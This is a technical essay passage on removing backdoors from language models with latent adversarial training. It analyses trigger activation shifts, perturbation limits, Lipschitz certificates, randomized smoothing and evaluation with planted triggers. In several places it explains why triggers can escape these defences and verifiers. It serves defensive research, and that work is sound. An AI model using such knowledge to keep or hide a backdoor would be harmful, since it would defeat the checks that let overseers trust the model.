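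The most direct way to test whether a match matters would be to stop the adversary from using the trigger's direction. A researcher who knows the trigger can subtract the component of $\delta$ along $\Delta$ after every step of the search, then train as usual. If the trigger still stops working, LAT doesn't need to reproduce that direction. If the backdoor survives, and the restricted attacks were as effective as unrestricted ones at producing the bad behaviour, the result would be the first good evidence that the match helps LAT remove the backdoor.

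## What would a mismatch mean for a claim that a backdoor is gone?

Latent adversarial training (LAT) may still have worked if the adversary's perturbations don't match the trigger shift, because training can disable a trigger whose internal state it never reached. Similarly, removing the German backdoor from a Llama model also suppressed the French one. But a mismatch limits what a defender can conclude from the training, and how much it matters depends on what the defender claims.

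### Three claims about removal

The weakest claim is that a known trigger no longer works. A defender can check this by adding the trigger to many prompts and reading the answers. If none of $n$ randomly chosen prompts produces the bad behaviour, the true rate is below about $3/n$ with 95% confidence. A clean result on 120 prompts therefore allows a rate of up to 2.5%, and lowering that limit to 0.1% takes about 3,000 prompts. The test doesn't involve activations, so a mismatch doesn't affect it. But the result doesn't extend to other strings, even ones that activate the same backdoor, such as the Latin trigger with its words reordered.

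A broader claim is that no trigger within a stated class works. If the class is small, the defender can try every trigger in it. A 50-token prompt has 51 places to insert a token, so with a vocabulary of 32,000 there are about 1.6 million ways to insert one. There are over a quadrillion ways to insert three tokens in a row, which is too many to try, so the defender needs a mathematical guarantee instead.

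*Certifying Language Model Robustness with Fuzzed Randomized Smoothing* (2025) gives a guarantee for classifiers of sentiment, offensive language and news topics. For each text, it computes a radius, the largest share of tokens that can change while the classification stays correct with high probability. A radius of 10% would rule out every trigger that replaces fewer than a tenth of the tokens in that text. The guarantee covers only a single label, whereas a chat model writes a whole answer.

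Guarantees for chat models have been much weaker. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) takes 50 harmful prompts and computes how many tokens an attacker could change in each one with a detector still guaranteed to flag it. With the detector's threshold at 0.1 or 0.5, the average was zero.

The broadest claim is that no trigger of any kind works. Testing can't establish this, because nobody can list the possible triggers. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks on fine-tuning, counts long text templates, themes, cues that cross languages and even embedding vectors among the triggers in use. The coverage proof is attractive here because it doesn't require knowing what a trigger looks like. But it relies on containment, so a mismatch matters most for this claim.

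### How much of the guarantee survives

Suppose a researcher measures the trigger shift on 100 prompts and finds lengths between 12 and 20.

With a perturbation limit of 25, the set contains all of these shifts and many other perturbations. The coverage proof then applies to these prompts if its other premises hold, even if the adversary's perturbations look nothing like the trigger shift.

With a limit of 18, the set might contain the shifts for 80 of the 100 prompts. Even a perfect search would then guarantee good behaviour on only those 80. Whoever planted the backdoor can try the trigger on many prompts and use the ones that work, so covering 80% of the prompts does not make the model 80% safe. Training may well carry over to the other 20, but the proof does not cover them.

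With a limit of 5, the set contains none of the shifts. The adversary may still produce the bad output in some other way, and the trainer may block that way completely. The defender then repeats the attack with new starting points, tries random perturbations of the same size and checks ordinary performance. The model passes every test, but the trigger still works because its shift leads to states that none of the tests reached. All the tests draw on the same set of perturbations, so they only seem to confirm one another.

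A test that allows larger perturbations might expose the backdoor, but large perturbations can also make a clean model misbehave, so misbehavior in that test would be hard to interpret.

Mishra and colleagues warn against treating successful steering as evidence that a model is vulnerable to prompts, and recommend evaluating steering and prompting separately. The same caution applies to a defender who treats a model's resistance to perturbations as evidence that it resists triggers.

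A guarantee that the backdoor is gone is possible only if the allowed perturbations include every activation shift the trigger causes. Even then, the search may miss a perturbation that produces the bad behavior, and the shifts the trigger causes may change during training.

### When the search finds nothing

A gradient search can find a bad perturbation, but it can't show that none remains. For this reason, adversarial training gives no guarantee, as Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) explain in *Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial on networks with provable robustness. If the worst perturbation causes a loss of 9 and the search finds only one that causes a loss of 2, training may reduce the loss from the one it found to 0.5 and leave the worst-case loss at 9.

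Repeating the search from random starting points can still miss a remaining bad region. If each attempt has a 1% chance of finding the region, there is a 37% chance that 100 attempts all miss it, and getting that chance below 5% takes about 300 attempts. If the gradient never leads to the region from any likely starting point, more attempts won't help. Brau and colleagues describe a recurring pattern in which a defence works against known attacks until someone builds a stronger attack or tunes an old one better.

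A complete verifier would either prove that no allowed perturbation changes the output or return one that does. For common ReLU networks, this problem is NP-complete, so no known method solves every case in a reasonable time as networks grow. Practical verifiers are incomplete, so they prove safety in some cases and return "unknown" in the rest.

### The trigger shift moves during training

In Casper and colleagues' formulation, LAT updates the layers before the perturbation as well as those after it. Let $f_0$ be the early layers before training and $f_T$ the same layers afterwards. The shift that matters for the finished model is

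$$\Delta_T = f_T(x_t)-f_T(x)$$

A researcher who measured the shift with $f_0$ and chose the limit to fit has checked containment for the wrong model.

Training could even push the trigger's shift out of the set of allowed perturbations. A model can withstand perturbations of a fixed length by making its activations larger. Suppose the early layers double their output and the later layers adjust. A perturbation of length 5 now has the effect that one of length 2.5 had before, while a trigger shift of length 4 has grown to 8 and no longer fits within a limit of 5. It is unknown whether LAT does this in practice, but recording the average length of the activations during training would show it. Scaling the limit with that average would correct for uniform growth, but not for growth specifically along the trigger's direction.

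Freezing the layers before the perturbation would prevent training from changing the shift that the trigger causes at that point. The model would then have to learn to ignore the trigger using only its later layers. If the adversary perturbs several layers, freezing works only for the earliest, because the shifts at the others still depend on layers that are being trained.

A claim that a backdoor is gone needs to be checked again after any later fine-tuning. Li, Liu and colleagues found that even harmless fine-tuning data can compromise a chat model's safety training. Their result concerns safety behaviour in general, not the return of a backdoor, but it is a good reason to limit a removal claim to one exact set of weights.

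### What a certificate would take

A certificate avoids the search by limiting how much any perturbation can do. Let $m$ be the model's safety margin on a prompt, for example the lead in score of the best acceptable next token over the best unacceptable one. Suppose each unit of perturbation changes the margin by at most $K$. After a perturbation $\delta$, the margin is at least

$$m-K\|\delta\|$$

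which stays above zero as long as $\|\delta\|<m/K$. The model is therefore safe against every perturbation within a radius of $m/K$, including ones that no search would find.

With $m=2$ and $K=0.5$, the radius is 4, which is too small to cover a trigger shift of length 20. To cover it, the margin would have to exceed 10 or $K$ would have to fall below 0.1. The certificate also applies to only one token, so a full answer needs a positive margin at every step.

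$K$ is called a Lipschitz constant. A large margin guarantees little unless $K$ is small. Brau and colleagues show that, for one picture in an ordinary image classifier, a margin of 10.2 falls to zero within a distance of about 0.07.

The simplest way to bound $K$ is to bound each layer and multiply, but the product is enormous in a deep network. Cutting a 32-layer model after layer 9 leaves 23 layers, each of which adds to the residual stream twice. If each addition has a Lipschitz constant of only 1, it can at most double a change in the stream. Over 46 additions the bound is $2^{46}$, or about 70 trillion, so a margin of 2 gives a radius of about $3 \times 10^{-14}$.

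Standard attention makes the problem worse because it has no finite Lipschitz constant. It computes its weights from the same activations it then combines, so its output can become arbitrarily sensitive as the activations grow. The sensitivity is bounded if the norms of the input vectors are bounded. *Semantic Smoothing for Language Models via Distribution Estimation and Embeddings* (2026) uses a result in which this bound grows with the square root of the number of tokens, so making a prompt four times as long doubles the bound for each attention layer.

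Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025), in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, tried to keep the constant small from the start of training by replacing the parts of the transformer that have no bound and limiting the size of the weights throughout. With a bound below 10, a model of 145 million parameters reached 21% accuracy on internet text, compared with 39.4% for an ordinary model. To match the ordinary model, they had to let the bound rise to $10^{264}$. Their bound covers the whole model and uses a different measure of length from the example above, but the difference in units hardly matters when the bound is that large.

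Such a bound may greatly overstate the model's real sensitivity. Newhouse and colleagues found that their model operates far from the worst case. Its largest activation on a batch of text was 160, compared with 148,480 for the ordinary model. A tighter bound may therefore exist, but it would have to be proved before a certificate could rely on it.

Measuring sensitivity on examples can make $K$ too low and the radius too large, because the most sensitive point in a sample may be far less sensitive than the worst point in the set. *TERM* (2026) bounds how far a change in activations can alter the next-token probabilities, but it assumes a limit on sensitivity along the path from the old activations to the new ones. To use this bound as a certificate against triggers, a defender would have to prove such a limit for every path in the perturbation set.

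Software errors can also produce false certificates. Brau and colleagues describe a flawed program that certified an image classifier as robust on 98.42% of test images, although attacks within the certified distance succeeded on an even larger share.

### How certified radii compare with real shifts

In *Rule vs. Consequence* (2026), a study of moral reasoning in language models, the residual stream at layer 10 has a length of about 50 in models that store numbers at 16 bits. The study steers its models with vectors 9% to 14% as long as the stream, which would be 4.5 to 7 for a stream of length 50. The radius of 4 in the example wouldn't cover even these steering vectors, and the proven bounds for whole transformers are far below 4. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional image classifiers.

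*Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models* (2025) offers a more direct comparison, but only at the embedding layer. It derives a radius within which changes to an embedding are harmless, and finds that most replacements of one token by another exceed it. The paper calls this analysis heuristic. Still, if replacing one ordinary token usually exceeds the radius, a trigger of several unusual tokens probably does too.

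Larger radii are available for simpler or smaller parts of a model. *Bounds of Chain-of-Thought Robustness* (2025) derives one for a simplified form of attention, and it shrinks as the norms of the input and internal activation vectors grow. In *WARP*, a method for repairing text classifiers, Hsu, Chen and colleagues (2026) certify a radius around an internal activation, much as LAT would require. They freeze the earlier layers, so the shift can't change. But their certificate covers only the last two layers of the classifier and the examples they repaired.

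So late in a classifier, a radius large enough to cover a trigger could also take in ordinary texts that deserve a different label.

Randomized smoothing gives a certificate without needing $K$ for the original model. The defender adds random noise many times and takes a majority vote. If noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ preserves the good behaviour 99% of the time, the formula in Brau and colleagues' tutorial gives a radius of about $2.33\sigma$. To cover a trigger shift of 20 at one token position, $\sigma$ must be about 8.6. In a residual stream of 4,096 numbers, that noise has a typical length of 550, or 11 times the length of the activations. A language model is very unlikely to work with that much noise added.

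### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Some theoretical work aims to remove backdoors without searching for them. In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) start from an earlier proof that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, an attacker can plant some backdoors that no practical test can detect. They compare this to washing one's hands, which removes germs whether or not anyone can see them.

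Their starting example is a program that adds numbers but gives wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs. To find $x+y$, they pick a random number $u$, use the program to compute $x+u$ and $y-u$, and add the two results with a third call. Each call has a 15% chance of error, so at least 55% of attempts give the right answer. Repeating this with new values of $u$ and taking the most common answer makes an error very unlikely, even if the program always fails when given $x$ and $y$ directly.

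Goldwasser and colleagues apply the same idea to a suspect model that predicts a number. Suppose the correct answer is close to a linear function of the inputs. To get a safe answer for an input $x^*$, the defender picks two random points on a line through $x^*$, gets the model's predictions there, and extends the line between those predictions to $x^*$. The defender repeats this many times and takes the median. This works even if the attacker has corrupted the model's answers at and around $x^*$, because the method samples across the whole range of inputs, where most answers are good.

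This also shows why randomized smoothing fails on a triggered input. Smoothing takes a vote among nearby inputs, and an attacker can corrupt all of them without noticeably reducing the model's average accuracy.

The guarantee depends on strong assumptions about the task:

- The correct answers must be close to a function of a known simple kind. Goldwasser and colleagues cover linear functions, polynomials and a class of yes-or-no functions that includes shallow decision trees.
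- Inputs must be spread uniformly over a known region.
- The suspect model must be accurate on average, which the defender can check with a modest number of labelled examples.

They make no assumption about the trigger or how the backdoor works, but they can require the model to be very accurate. In the basic linear method with $n$ input numbers, the model's error on most inputs must be at most $1/(20n)$ of the error the defender will accept, which is about 1/82,000 for 4,096 input numbers.

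They also prove that no such method can work for every task. If the correct answers follow no pattern, the defender can learn nothing about $x^*$ from the model's answers on other inputs, and might as well train a new model. They report that Christiano and three co-authors proved a similar limit in the same year for defenders who can inspect the weights.

Language models are far from meeting these conditions. Prompts aren't uniformly distributed, a prompt can have many good answers, and nobody has shown that good answers follow a simple function. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether the same approach would work for broader kinds of real-world data, and whether access to the weights would help.

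### A test with known triggers

A defender who can't prove containment can still measure how often it holds. An evaluator could start from the design of Casper and colleagues' experiments with planted backdoors, and make it more demanding by planting a wide range of backdoors and keeping the triggers secret from the team that runs LAT. That team would have to fix its perturbation limit, layers and token positions in advance.

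After training, the evaluator would measure how much each trigger shifts the final model's activations, at the same layers and positions that the adversary could perturb, and record whether the trigger still works. Each combination of these two results has a different meaning.

| | Trigger no longer works | Trigger still works |
|---|---|---|
| **Shift inside the perturbation set** | Consistent with the coverage argument | The search missed a bad perturbation, or training stopped too early |
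| **Shift outside the perturbation set** | Training removed the backdoor without covering its state | The perturbation set was too small, or training on it didn't carry over |

If many backdoors disappeared after LAT even though their activation shifts lay outside the perturbation set, LAT would be a useful defence whose success doesn't depend on covering those shifts. If backdoors survived even though their shifts lay inside the set, the evaluator could start a gradient search from the real trigger shift and see how far the ordinary search had been from finding it. The same training without perturbations would serve as a control.

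Results from planted backdoors may not apply to unknown triggers. If none of 40 planted backdoors survives, the survival rate is below about 7% with 95% confidence, but only for the kinds of backdoor tested. Planted backdoors tend to resemble one another. Casper and colleagues, for instance, planted eight backdoors in a text classifier, each by copying a single mislabelled text into the training data 250 times.

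Li, Liu and colleagues tested attacks and defences under common conditions and found that a defence's success depended on the model's architecture and earlier safety training. One attack that others had reported as nearly perfect on larger models failed completely on models of 1 to 4 billion parameters. A test on small models could therefore miss backdoors that work only in large ones.

A real attacker's backdoor is also not a random draw from the evaluator's collection. Researchers have found that backdoors designed against a particular defence can make that defence less effective, so success against backdoors planted without that aim probably overstates the protection.
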